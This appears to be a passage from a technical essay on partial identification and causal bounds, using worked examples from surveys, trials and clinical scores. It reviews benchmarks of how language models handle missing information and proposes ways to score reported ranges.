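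The table also shows why the width is always 1 for a yes-or-no outcome. Every patient has two possible effects that differ by 1, so the highest and lowest averages also differ by 1, whatever the recovery rates are. Without any data, the average effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. But zero is a possible effect in every row, so these data alone can never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average. James Robins (1989) and Charles Manski (1990) derived these bounds independently, according to *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014).

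### Narrowing the range with assumptions

Suppose the drug never prevents a recovery. This is a monotonicity assumption, meaning that the treatment can move the outcome in only one direction. It rules out every −1 in the table, so the lower bound rises to 0. The upper bound stays at 0.65 because it was already calculated as if the drug harmed nobody.

A second monotonicity assumption concerns who takes the drug. We might assume that the patients who took it were already healthier, so that they would have recovered at least as often as the others whether everyone took the drug or no one did. The difference between the two groups' recovery rates, 70 and 40 percent, is then at least as large as the drug's effect, so the upper bound on the effect falls to 0.30.

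| Maintained assumptions | Bounds on the average treatment effect |
|---|---|
| None about the effect or about who takes the drug | −0.35 to 0.65 |
| The drug never prevents a recovery | 0 to 0.65 |
| Those who took it would have recovered at least as often as the others either way | −0.35 to 0.30 |
| Both of the above | 0 to 0.30 |
| Those who took it would have recovered exactly as often as the others either way | 0.30 |

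Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger, but the law doesn't measure how credible any assumption is. We also can't use it to rank the assumptions in the second and third rows, since neither implies the other. A doctor who knows the drug would have to judge how credible each assumption is.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recalls a warning from Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they make a quantity identifiable.

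A weak assumption can sometimes settle the sign of an effect. Richardson and colleagues use Robins's invented example of 2,000 patients with HIV, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT. In each group 500 patients died, which is 36 percent of those who took AZT and 83 percent of those who did not. With no assumption, the effect of AZT on the risk of death lies between −0.70 and 0.30. If sicker patients were more likely to choose AZT, those who took it would have died at least as often as the others had both groups taken it, or had neither. Under this assumption, AZT lowers the risk of death by at least the observed difference of 48 percentage points. The bounds narrow to −0.70 and −0.48, though the exact effect is still not identified.

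### An offer that some people decline

A randomised offer can determine the sign of a treatment's effect without assuming anything about whom the treatment helps. Suppose researchers offer a training course to a random half of the unemployed people in a town. Of those offered the course, 60 percent accept, and nobody in the control group can take it. A year later, 32 percent of the control group have jobs. Of everyone offered the course, 36 percent took it and have jobs, and 14 percent declined it and have jobs.

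Because the offers were random, the control group should contain the same mix of people. About 40 percent of the controls would have declined the course, and if the offer itself has no effect on them, 14 percent of all controls are people who would have declined and have jobs. The remaining 18 percent with jobs must be people who would have accepted. This lets us fill in all but one of the employment rates:

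| | Share | Employed without the course | Employed with the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 60% | 18/60 = 30% | 36/60 = 60% |
| Would decline | 40% | 14/40 = 35% | Not observed |

The effect on people who accept is therefore 0.30, and it is identified. If u is the unknown employment rate that people who decline would have after taking the course, the average effect on the whole population is

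0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × (u − 0.35) = 0.04 + 0.4u.

The population effect lies between 0.04 and 0.44, and the width of that range, 0.40, is the share of people who decline. The effect is not identified, but it must be positive. Even if the course stopped every decliner who now has a job from finding one, the jobs lost would equal 14 percent of the population, while the net gain among accepters equals 18 percent.

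A reply that the population effect "cannot be determined" is correct if it means that no single value follows from the data, and CausalDS would accept it. But the same reply would also be correct for the drug data, where the effect could be harmful, and for a town with no data at all. A reader cannot tell from it that the course would raise employment by at least 4 points if everyone took it, or that a gain of 50 points is impossible. Replying "0.30" would be the instrument mistake described earlier.

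In a real trial with the same structure, researchers assigned some participants to cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, and others to a placebo. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, and 38.8 percent of those assigned to the drug did not take it. Richardson and colleagues could still bound the drug's effect. They estimate that if everyone took it, the chance of a cholesterol reduction of at least 28 units would rise by between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points.

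The sign of the effect is harder to determine when people without an offer can also get the treatment. In the earlier voucher example, two pass rates were missing instead of one. Filling in the worst and best values for both gives bounds of −0.11 and 0.49 on the average effect of tutoring. If we assume that tutoring never harms anyone's result, the lower bound rises to 0.04.

Researchers often avoid this problem by reporting only the effect on people whose treatment the instrument changes. Manski objects that this replaces the question that matters for policy with one that has a precise answer. The objection is weaker for a town that plans only to repeat the offer, as with the voucher scheme, but a town that plans to make the course compulsory needs to know the effect on the whole population.

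### The Balke–Pearl linear programme

In the training example, one unknown number determines the population effect, so we can find the bounds by hand. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) gives a general method for other cases with a yes-or-no offer, treatment and outcome. The method starts by sorting people into types. A person can respond to an offer in four ways: always take the treatment, never take it, take it only with an offer, or take it only without one. The outcome can also respond to treatment in four ways: good either way, bad either way, good only with treatment, or good only without it. Combining these gives 4 × 4 = 16 types.

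The unknowns are the shares of the population that belong to each type. They cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Each observed frequency is the sum of the shares of four types. For example, people in the control group who are untreated and have a bad outcome must be of a type that goes untreated when not offered treatment and has a bad outcome without it. The average treatment effect is the share of people whom the treatment helps minus the share whom it harms. Finding its lowest and highest possible values under these constraints is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly.

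For this particular problem, Balke and Pearl also derived formulas. The lower bound is the largest of eight expressions in the observed frequencies, and the upper bound is the smallest of another eight. In the training example, the expression that sets the lower bound adds the 36 percent who took the course and have jobs to the 68 percent of controls without jobs, then subtracts 1:

0.36 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.04.

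The one that sets the upper bound subtracts the 24 percent who took the course and have no job, and the 32 percent of controls with jobs, from 1:

1 − 0.24 − 0.32 = 0.44.

The method requires a valid instrument, but it allows for the possibility that an offer discourages some people from taking the treatment. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) solves the programme in this form by computer and, when there are several instruments, keeps only the values that all their intervals share.

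The bounds can contradict a simple comparison. In an invented example from Balke and Pearl, a company mails antacid samples to a random tenth of households. Of the people who take the antacid, 50 percent develop ulcers, compared with 26 percent of those who don't, so it looks harmful. But people who receive a sample are less likely to take the antacid than people who don't receive one (31 against 64 percent) and more likely to develop ulcers (81 against 36 percent). The bounds on the antacid's average effect on the risk of ulcers are −0.23 and −0.15, so it must prevent more ulcers than it causes.

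### Why sharpness matters

A range can be correct but wider than necessary because it ignores some of the available information. If we ignored the control group in the training example and applied the worst-case formula to the people with an offer, we would get bounds of −0.38 and 0.62. The true effect lies between them, but we would no longer know that it is positive.

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) gives an example with three treatments for high blood pressure, where the goal is to bound the share of patients who would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. An older method puts this share between 0.428 and 0.588, which leaves open whether these patients are a majority. With the same data and assumptions, the paper's formulas narrow the range to 0.509 to 0.588, so these patients must be a majority.

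Combining several ranges can also produce a much narrower one. In an example from Manski, three clinicians treat different groups of patients, and because some outcomes are missing, the groups' survival rates are known only to within ranges of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If we assume the true rate is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 0.5 to 0.6. The second range sets the upper bound and the third sets the lower one, so the first contributes nothing to the result, even though it is the narrowest.

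More information about each person may also narrow the bounds. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) presents a simulated experiment in which the Balke–Pearl bounds are wide and include zero. Calculating the bounds separately for people with different measured characteristics, then averaging them, gives very narrow bounds that exclude zero. This works because the expression that sets the bound can differ between groups. It would not narrow the worst-case range for a survey, where the same formula applies to every group, so averaging always returns the original range.

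### The objection that bounds are too wide

Many researchers find such ranges useless. The bounds on the poll run from about 1 to 99 percent, and worst-case bounds on a treatment effect always include zero. In *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*, Locher, Richardson and Stensrud (2026) cite a survey that found no use of partial identification in more than 300 instrumental-variable studies from leading journals. They suggest that wide bounds may be one reason.

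Their own example shows how implausible the extremes can be. In a trial of 40,373 women with extremely dense breast tissue, researchers invited some to have MRI scans in addition to mammograms. About 41 percent of those invited declined, and no one in the control group had the scans. The bounds on the average effect of the scans on breast cancer incidence are −0.0045 and 0.402. The upper bound requires that every woman who declined the scans would have developed cancer if she had been scanned, although only 0.5 percent of these women developed it without a scan.

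Robins and Sander Greenland answered the general objection in a 1996 passage quoted by Richardson and colleagues. They accepted that bounds are often too wide to decide a question of public health, but saw this as a reason to report them alongside other analyses, because the width shows how much a decision depends on prior beliefs. In the poll, for example, only an assumption about the people who never answered narrows the range of 1 to 99 percent to an estimate of 54.4 percent.

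The width of the bounds also helps us see which assumptions are worth debating. Locher and colleagues analyse an experiment that offered people Medicaid, a public health insurance programme in the United States, and measured their use of health care. About 57 percent of people would not enrol even with an offer, and 13 percent would get coverage even without one. The bounds on the average effect are −0.29 and 0.42, and their width of about 0.70 is the sum of these two shares. Assuming that insurance does not reduce the use of care in the smaller group therefore changes little, and the bounds become −0.26 and 0.42. A stronger assumption uses observed differences to limit how much each group can differ from the people whose coverage the offer changes, and it narrows the bounds to 0.14 and 0.22.

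The objection is a good reason not to stop at the worst case. In the MRI trial, Locher and colleagues calculate that scans would have to more than double the cancer risk of the women who declined before the average effect stopped being beneficial. A reader who finds that implausible can conclude that the scans reduce incidence on average. If we assume that scans multiply this group's risk by at most 1.2, the bounds become −0.0045 and −0.0021. These results are more useful than the original range, but we had to work out what was missing before we could reach them.

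### Bounds and confidence intervals

A confidence interval also has a lower and an upper end, but it measures sampling error. Suppose the 100 people in the survey are a random sample from a large city, and we want the share of yeses in the whole city. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around 0.60 is 0.49 to 0.71. It looks much like the bounds of 0.42 and 0.72, but it relies on the assumption that non-respondents resemble respondents. The difference becomes clear in a larger sample with the same proportions:

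| People asked | Confidence interval, if non-respondents resemble respondents | Estimated bounds, no assumption | Bounds widened for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.41 to 0.73 |

More data reduce only the sampling error, as in the survey of couples. A model that answers "60 percent, plus or minus 11" has therefore given a range but not the bounds.

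The last column uses a method published by Guido Imbens and Manski in 2004, which widens the estimated bounds into an interval that contains the true share with at least 95 percent probability. A more cautious interval contains the whole identified set with that probability, and for 100 people it runs from 0.32 to 0.81. The first interval can be narrower because the true share cannot be close to both ends of a wide range at once, so only an error at one end is likely to exclude it.

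In a study of a whooping cough vaccine, vaccinated people who caught the disease were 31 percentage points less likely to have a severe case than unvaccinated people who caught it, with a confidence interval of 23 to 38 points. But the vaccine also prevents some infections, so the two groups may differ. Richardson and colleagues consider the effect on people who would have caught the disease with or without the vaccine. The estimated bounds on the reduction are 15 and 57 points, or 4 and 70 after allowing for sampling error. The vaccine still reduces severity, but the original confidence interval greatly understated the uncertainty about how much.

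Sampling error also affects whether we can rely on the sign of an effect. In the training example, the lower bound of 0.04 is the difference between two observed shares, 0.36 and 0.32. The standard error of that difference is about 0.05 with 200 people in each group, so the true lower bound could easily be negative. With 2,000 in each group, it falls to 0.015, and the data provide good evidence that the course would raise employment if everyone took it.

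## Decisions that missing information cannot change

We often want a number only to make a choice, and bounds can settle the choice even when they don't determine the number. In the training example, the course would raise employment by between 4 and 44 percentage points if everyone took it. A town that requires a gain of at least 3 points can make the course compulsory, because every value in the identified set is above 3. A town that requires 50 points can decide against it. A town that requires 10 points must find out more or adopt a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

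A rule g turns each value of the quantity θ into a choice. The decision is identified if g gives the same choice for every value in the identified set, even if θ is not identified. The statistician Leonard Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property whether the Democrats or the Republicans won the next presidential election, so he need not wait for the result.

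### The CHADS2 stroke score

Doctors use the CHADS2 score to assess the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If some items are unknown, we find the lowest possible score by counting them all as absent and the highest by counting them all as present.

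| Known | Missing | Possible scores | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stroke | The other four items | 2 to 6 | High risk |
| Hypertension, but no heart failure or stroke, and under 75 | Diabetes | 1 to 2 | Not identified |
| No hypertension, heart failure or stroke, and under 75 | Diabetes | 0 to 1 | Not high risk |

The first patient's category is identified even with four items missing, while the second patient's is not identified with only one missing. The third patient's record lacks the same item as the second's, diabetes, but its value cannot change the third patient's category. A category is identified when all possible scores fall on the same side of the threshold, that is, when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, where S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest possible scores and T is the threshold.

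### Eight models on 94 cases

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 short cases based on 16 medical scoring systems, including CHADS2. The description is complete in 32 cases, incomplete but enough to identify the category in 30, and not enough to identify it in 32. The model must answer that the patient meets a criterion, that the patient does not meet it, or that it cannot determine which.

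A model could fail because it does not know a scoring system, so the researchers asked each model to explain all 16 systems and tested it only on those it explained correctly. OpenAI's o3-pro explained all 16 correctly, and Llama 4 Maverick explained 11.

The basic prompt asked only for a verdict. A second prompt told the model to think step by step. A cautious prompt kept that instruction, warned that mistakes would have extreme consequences and send the user to prison, and told the model to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. All eight models got at least 93 percent of the complete cases right with every prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct replies on the incomplete cases.

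| Model | Identified, basic prompt | Identified, cautious prompt | Not identified, basic prompt | Not identified, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 85 | 11 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 97 | 97 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 86 | 57 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 43 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93 | 93 | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 62 | 64 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89 | 89 | 32 | 43 |
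| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 72 | 62 | 69 |

Models failed to abstain on non-identified cases much more often than they answered identified cases incorrectly. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.2 abstained correctly on only 3 of 28 non-identified cases. Telling it to think step by step raised this to 57 percent, and adding warnings about prison did not raise it further.

Asking a model to check its own answer in a new session did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro got half of the non-identified cases wrong when thinking step by step, but then judged 29 of its 30 answers correct.

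### Filling in plausible values

The step-by-step prompt made the models write out their reasoning, so a physician could classify their errors. The models gave 125 wrong replies out of 666. (The paper's text puts the total at 333, but its counts for each model add up to 666.) In 102 of the errors (81.6 percent), the physician found that the model had assumed plausible values for the missing items and drawn a conclusion from them. Statisticians call this imputation.

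In one case, the question was whether a man's acute pancreatitis was severe, defined as a score of at least 3 on eight items. Four items were normal and four blood tests were missing, so the score could be anything from 0 to 4. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing tests and correctly noted that three of them would have to be abnormal for the case to count as severe. It then concluded that the case was not severe because the known results were normal. "Probably not severe" might have been a reasonable reply, but the known results did not determine whether the patient met the criterion.

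The 81.6 percent figure is weaker evidence about how models reason than it appears. With this prompt, the models made 102 errors on the non-identified cases, exactly the number of imputation errors. The physician may have classified every definite verdict on such a case as imputation, in which case the figure mainly shows what share of the errors were on non-identified cases. Examples like Gemini's are better evidence of the reasoning behind the errors.

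Another 18 errors came from assuming that any missing information prevents an answer. In one case, a newborn scored a total of 7 on four of the five items of the Apgar score, which rates a baby's condition at birth. A total of 7 or more counts as normal. The fifth item, muscle tone, was missing, but it could only add points. GPT-5.2 replied that it could not determine the category because one item was missing.

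In *RealFin* (2026), researchers removed a necessary premise from finance questions. Models often filled in the missing premise with a default assumption and chose one of the answers.

Filling in missing values can be sound if it is done more than once. In multiple imputation, statisticians fill the gaps repeatedly with different plausible values and use the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty that the gaps cause. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren (2026) tested whether a model's answers spread out in the same way by asking GPT-4o mini each of 400 questions ten times, with and without the passage that contained the answer. Without the passage, many answers varied, but on 41 questions the model gave essentially the same wrong answer every time. For example, when asked what AFC stands for, it kept naming the Asian football body instead of the American Football Conference.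 Consistent answers from this small, older model therefore did not prove that the information determined the answer.

### Whether the two errors must trade off

Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt in ClinDet-Bench, those with higher accuracy on cases where the given information did not determine the answer tended to have lower accuracy on cases where it did (rank correlation −0.45). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing missed abstentions inevitably increases unnecessary ones.

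The paper's table contradicts this. Compared with the basic prompt, the cautious prompt improved six of the eight models on the non-identified cases without making them worse on the identified ones. GPT-4o improved on both. The other two models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, also improved on the non-identified cases but made more errors on the identified ones. Across all eight models, the cautious prompt cut errors on non-identified cases from 126 to 82 and raised errors on identified cases from 24 to 29.

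The correlation largely reflects differences between models. With the basic prompt alone, it is about −0.54 across the eight models, perhaps because some abstain more readily than others. A correlation across models does not imply that a given model must get worse on one kind of case to improve on the other. That trade-off would occur if the prompt changed only the model's general willingness to answer, as happened with the silent models in SILICA. The test included at most 32 cases of each kind per model, so it could easily have missed a small decline on one kind.

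In a larger test, *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from half of 990 multiple-choice medical questions and allowed models to abstain. With a cautious prompt, models chose an option on about 48 percent of the altered questions, down from about 70 percent. Four of the five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, lost an average of only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions, while Grok 3 lost more. However, the test removed answer options rather than facts, so the facts of a case may still have determined the right answer even when it was not listed.

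Handler and colleagues also used 861 open-ended health questions, some of which lacked necessary context. When a question lacking context gave no hint of danger, the models answered too soon in 73 to 96 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 36 percent when it contained signs of urgency. The cautious prompt reduced premature answers by 4 to 8 percentage points over the whole set. It did not appear to increase false abstentions. On questions with enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the patient elsewhere an average of 3.5 percent of the time with either prompt. These figures are less certain than those from a fixed answer key because language models did the scoring.

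### Counting facts instead of checking the range

ClinDet-Bench makes its incomplete cases by removing more and more facts from complete ones, so cases with fewer facts are more likely to be non-identified. A model could therefore do fairly well with the shortcut of abstaining whenever few facts remain, much as it could do well on TreeCut by counting equations.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut in their follow-up, *When to Stop Asking*. They showed models two cases with the same number of missing items and asked which one contained enough information to settle the category. Because the model had to choose one, its general willingness to abstain could not affect the result, and guessing would be wrong half the time.

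In one pair, the first patient is 80 and has heart failure but not diabetes, so the CHADS2 score is between 2 and 5. The second has hypertension but neither heart failure nor diabetes, so the score is between 1 and 4. The researchers then added the second patient's age, 68, which lowers the highest possible score to 3 but still does not determine the category. In another version, they instead added an irrelevant sentence about the mother's osteoarthritis. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices over 120 pairs, with each addition made to the non-identified case.

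| Model | Reasoning | Nothing added | Relevant fact added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 34.2 | 52.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 42.5 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Off | 34.2 | 49.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0 | 24.2 | 10.8 |

Adding a relevant fact that did not settle anything made every model more likely to choose the wrong case. The models seem to have taken more relevant information as a sign that they had enough. Length alone does not explain this, because without reasoning an irrelevant sentence had the opposite effect. Reasoning mostly removed the effect of the irrelevant sentence, but Opus and Qwen still made many more errors with the relevant fact than without it. GPT-5.5 at its maximum setting went from two errors to six, which could be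 due to chance.

The fall in GPT-5.5's error rate from 34.2 to 1.7 percent is also evidence that reducing missed abstentions need not increase false ones. The test's format rules out a change in willingness to abstain, so the model must have become better at telling the two kinds of case apart, and that ability can reduce both errors. The test does not show whether GPT-5.5 would use this ability when given a single case and asked for a verdict.

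### Asking only what could change the decision

A doctor can often obtain a missing fact, but each question or test takes time and some tests carry risks. The range of possible scores shows which facts are worth obtaining. On the HEART score for chest pain, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. If the only missing item is a blood test worth up to 2 points, the result could move a patient who has 2 points so far to moderate risk, but a patient who has none would stay at low risk whatever the result.

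Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, built a system in which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the doctor's notes and marks each item as present, absent or unknown. An ordinary program then computes the possible scores and asks only about unknown items that could change the category. Vera Zúñiga compared the system with three alternatives on 1,200 invented emergency cases, in half of which the notes left the category open. One alternative was an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 that could ask questions and run a score calculator. A simulated clinician answered the questions.

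| Method | Correct category | Questions per case | Questions that could not change the category | Answered too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for every missing item | 99.4% | 1.78 | 48.1% | 0% |
| Program asks only what could matter | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 99.6% | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Count missing items as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 0% | 40.0% |

The imputation method in the last row counts missing items as normal. In 40 percent of cases, it gave an answer before the known facts determined the risk category. Most of these answers were right because most missing findings really were normal, so the method's 91.2 percent accuracy does not show how often it answered too early. Its errors mostly underestimated risk. It put 8.5 percent of patients in a category that was too low, compared with 0.1 percent for each of the other methods.

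Opus 5.5 almost never answered too early, which suggests that the high rates of missed abstention in ClinDet-Bench do not carry over to a newer model that can ask questions and use a calculator. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or did not know, the model's accuracy fell to 83.5 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for the program. The model also answered too early in 2.7 percent of these cases, while the program never did.

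Savage regretted that the sure-thing principle settles so few decisions. Vera Zúñiga examined 584 published case reports and found that the documented facts settled the patient's category on a clinical score in 52 percent of them, though the share varied widely by score. It was 90 percent for PERC, a checklist for ruling out a blood clot in the lung, because a single failed criterion decides the result. The share was only 13 percent for HEART, where several items usually have to be known before the missing ones can no longer change the category.

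## Whether models can report bounds, and how to score them

In the survey of 100 people, 70 replied and 42 of them said yes, so the share of yeses among all 100 lies between 0.42 and 0.72. A language model has to do four things to report that range properly:

1. Notice that the replies do not determine the share.
2. Name what is missing, which is the answers of the 30 non-respondents or an assumption that would replace them.
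3. Compute valid bounds, meaning a range that contains every value the information allows.
4. Narrow the range to the sharp bounds.

A model could do some of these steps without the others. It could give the range 0 to 1 without reading the survey, because that range is valid for any share.

### No direct test so far

Nearly all the evidence on language models is about whether they notice that information is missing. There is less on whether they can name what is missing, and Li and colleagues found that the two abilities were only weakly related. No published experiment appears to have asked language models for the bounds on a partially identified quantity and checked their answers against the correct bounds, so we don't know how often models get bounds right or how often they offer them unasked.

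In simple cases, arithmetic is unlikely to stop a model from reporting bounds. The survey bounds take one addition and two divisions, and a model with a command line could solve the Balke–Pearl problem with a short program. In the irrigation task from CausalDS, Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in its reasoning trace that an instrument yields only Balke–Pearl bounds when the treatment is yes-or-no. But CausalDS accepts only an abstention when an effect is not identified, so its grader would mark even sharp bounds wrong.

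*HypoSpace* (2025) is the closest test of set-valued answers. In it, models list the hypotheses that fit the evidence instead of choosing one. On its hard Boolean logic problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 50 percent of the hypotheses on average, Claude Opus 4 found 17 percent and GPT-4o found 14 percent. These models are old, and the task also differs from finding bounds. Bounds depend only on the two extreme members of a set, so a model could get them right with few of the hypotheses or wrong with most of them.

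Other studies combine language models with partial identification, but the researchers derive the bounds. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, treat models' yes-or-no labels as error-prone measurements and derive bounds on how common the labelled trait is. They show that under weak assumptions about the errors, the trait's prevalence could be anywhere from 0 to 1, however many models supply labels. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) similarly uses ratings from four language models to bound changes in employment after 2022.

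One prompt in *Elicitation Matters* (2026) comes close to asking for a range. It warns the model that many different surfaces fit the given points equally well, but then asks for a single predicted value. The model can act on the warning only by making that prediction more cautious.

### Confidence intervals that are too narrow

The closest quantitative evidence is on the 95 percent confidence intervals that models gave for identified effects in CausalDS. Leban and colleagues examined 2,231 of these intervals from twelve models and found that only 39 percent contained the true value, when about 95 percent should have. The share was 79 percent when the models had clean data and 29 percent when they had the noisiest measurements. GPT-6 Astra, which was by far the best at abstaining, reached only 46 percent.

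Of the 1,358 intervals that missed, 72.5 percent were centred close enough to the true effect but were too narrow. The median interval in this group would have had to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value. Most of the others had a poor central estimate.

Leban and colleagues count an estimate as "close enough" if its error, divided by one plus the size of the true effect, is at most 0.25. This standard is generous because it allows large relative errors when effects are small. On one front-door task, the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate counts as acceptable although it is only about a seventh of the true effect. Measurement noise had weakened the association the model was estimating, and more rows of equally noisy data would not have corrected this.

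These results mainly concern estimation error, because the effects are identified. Judging how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample is a different task from working out which values the information allows, so a model could do one badly and the other well. The results are a reason to check whether models also make bounds too narrow, but they are not evidence that models do so.

One CausalDS task is an exception because a gap in its data resembles non-identification. Everyone in the lowest half of the confounder's range received the treatment, and no one in the top tenth did. Treated and untreated people can't be compared within those groups, so the estimate depends on how the analyst extrapolates. Linear or quadratic adjustment gives an effect of 0.34 to 0.41, close to the true 0.42, but a more flexible curve gives 0.11. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in its three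 runs. The answer key treats the effect as identified because it relies on the causal graph, but these data do not determine the effect without an assumption about the shape of the curve. A range covering several plausible shapes would have been more informative than a confidence interval based on one.

### Why the usual interval score misfires

CausalDS grades confidence intervals with the interval score, a standard measure in which lower is better. For a reported range from l to u and a true value τ, the score is

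(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from τ to the range),

where the distance is zero if τ lies inside the range. For a 95 percent interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance. This works well for identified quantities. The first term discourages needlessly wide ranges and the second discourages overconfidence. On average, a forecaster does best by reporting the central 95 percent of the values it considers likely.

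Suppose a test-maker uses this score for the survey. The score requires a true value, so the test-maker invents answers for the 30 non-respondents and hides the resulting share from the model. The table compares the correct bounds with a narrow guess around 0.60.

| Hidden share | Score for 0.42 to 0.72 | Score for 0.58 to 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 + 40 × 0.08 = 3.24 |

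The correct bounds always score 0.30. The guess does much better if the hidden share is 0.60 and much worse if it is 0.50. If these are the only two possibilities, the guess has the better average score when 0.60 comes up more than about 92 percent of the time. A test-maker who gives the non-respondents the same pattern of answers as the respondents would therefore reward models for assuming that pattern.

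If the hidden shares are spread evenly between 0.42 and 0.72, the guess's average score rises to about 2.41 (lower is better). The correct bounds average 0.30, but a range from 0.4275 to 0.7125 averages 0.2925, which is slightly better, because the average score is best when the range leaves out the outermost 5 percent of likely values.

The ranking of the replies therefore depends on how the test-maker chose the hidden share, and the survey contains no information about that choice. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) likewise point out that even unlimited data determine only the bounds on a causal effect, and that any belief about where the effect lies between them comes from prior assumptions. For this reason, they trained their model, which works on tables of data rather than text, to predict the two bounds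 instead of a distribution for the effect.

A test-maker could take the hidden values from real data instead. The interval score would then reward models for knowing how such quantities usually turn out, which is useful but is a different skill from recognizing what the given information determines. In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026), the shares of people with credit-card debt and with car loans allow the overlap between the two groups to be anything from 0 to 40.6 percent, and the observed overlap was 28.0 percent. A narrow range around 28 would get an excellent score, even though the two shares give no reason to choose 28. Even assuming that the two kinds of debt are unrelated would give too low an estimate. The bounds imply that the smaller share is 40.6 percent and the larger is at most 59.4 percent, so the overlap would then be at most 24.1 percent.

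### Scoring against the identified set

The question itself determines the identified set, so the test-maker doesn't need a hidden value. We can compare the reported range with that set in three ways. Containment holds if the range includes the whole set, which makes the range valid. Excess width is the length of the part of the range outside the set, and it is zero for sharp bounds. Overlap is the length the range and the set share, divided by the length they cover together.

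Suppose a model reports a range of 0.50 to 0.70 for the survey, where the identified set is 0.42 to 0.72. The range fails containment because it omits 0.42 to 0.50 and 0.70 to 0.72, a total of 0.10. Its excess width is zero because it lies entirely inside the identified set. Its overlap is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The table gives the results for this and other replies.

| Reported range | Contains the whole set | Excess width | Overlap |
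|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 to 0.72 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.37 to 0.82 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.49 to 0.71 | No | 0 | 0.73 |
| 0.58 to 0.62 | No | 0 | 0.13 |

No single column is enough to judge a model's ranges. A model that always answers "0 to 1" passes containment every time, and a model that always gives a narrow guess near the middle has no excess width. Overlap penalises both faults but doesn't distinguish between them. The ranges 0.37 to 0.82 and 0.50 to 0.70 have the same overlap, but only the wider one is guaranteed to contain the true share. The range 0.49 to 0.71, the ordinary confidence interval for 100 people, has a higher overlap than either, although it is calculated without accounting for the missing answers.

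An even looser rule accepts any range that overlaps the correct one. *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), a test of reading values from figures in materials science, accepts a reply of 270–300 when the correct range is 250–275. That may be reasonable when the range only allows for imprecise reading of a graph. For the survey, the rule would accept 0.70 to 0.95, which leaves out almost all the possible values.

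Researchers already use similar measures for programs that estimate bounds from tables of data. *IV-ICL* (2026) checks whether the estimated range contains the true one, and reports its width as a fraction of the width of the worst-case bounds. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) measures the error at each end. The most accurate programs in its comparison used a pretrained model only to predict the required frequencies, and computed the bounds by an explicit procedure. However, the size of the error at each end does not show whether a range contains every possible value. If the true bounds are 0.42 and 0.72, ranges of 0.34 to 0.80 and 0.50 to 0.64 are both wrong by 0.08 at each end, but only the first contains every possible share.

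### Scoring ranges when only the outcome is known

Scoring against the identified set requires knowing the set. *IV-ICL* has exact bounds only for fully synthetic data. For its data from real trials, it has an estimate of the effect but no true bounds. A score that needs only an observed outcome and still rewards an honest range most would therefore be useful.

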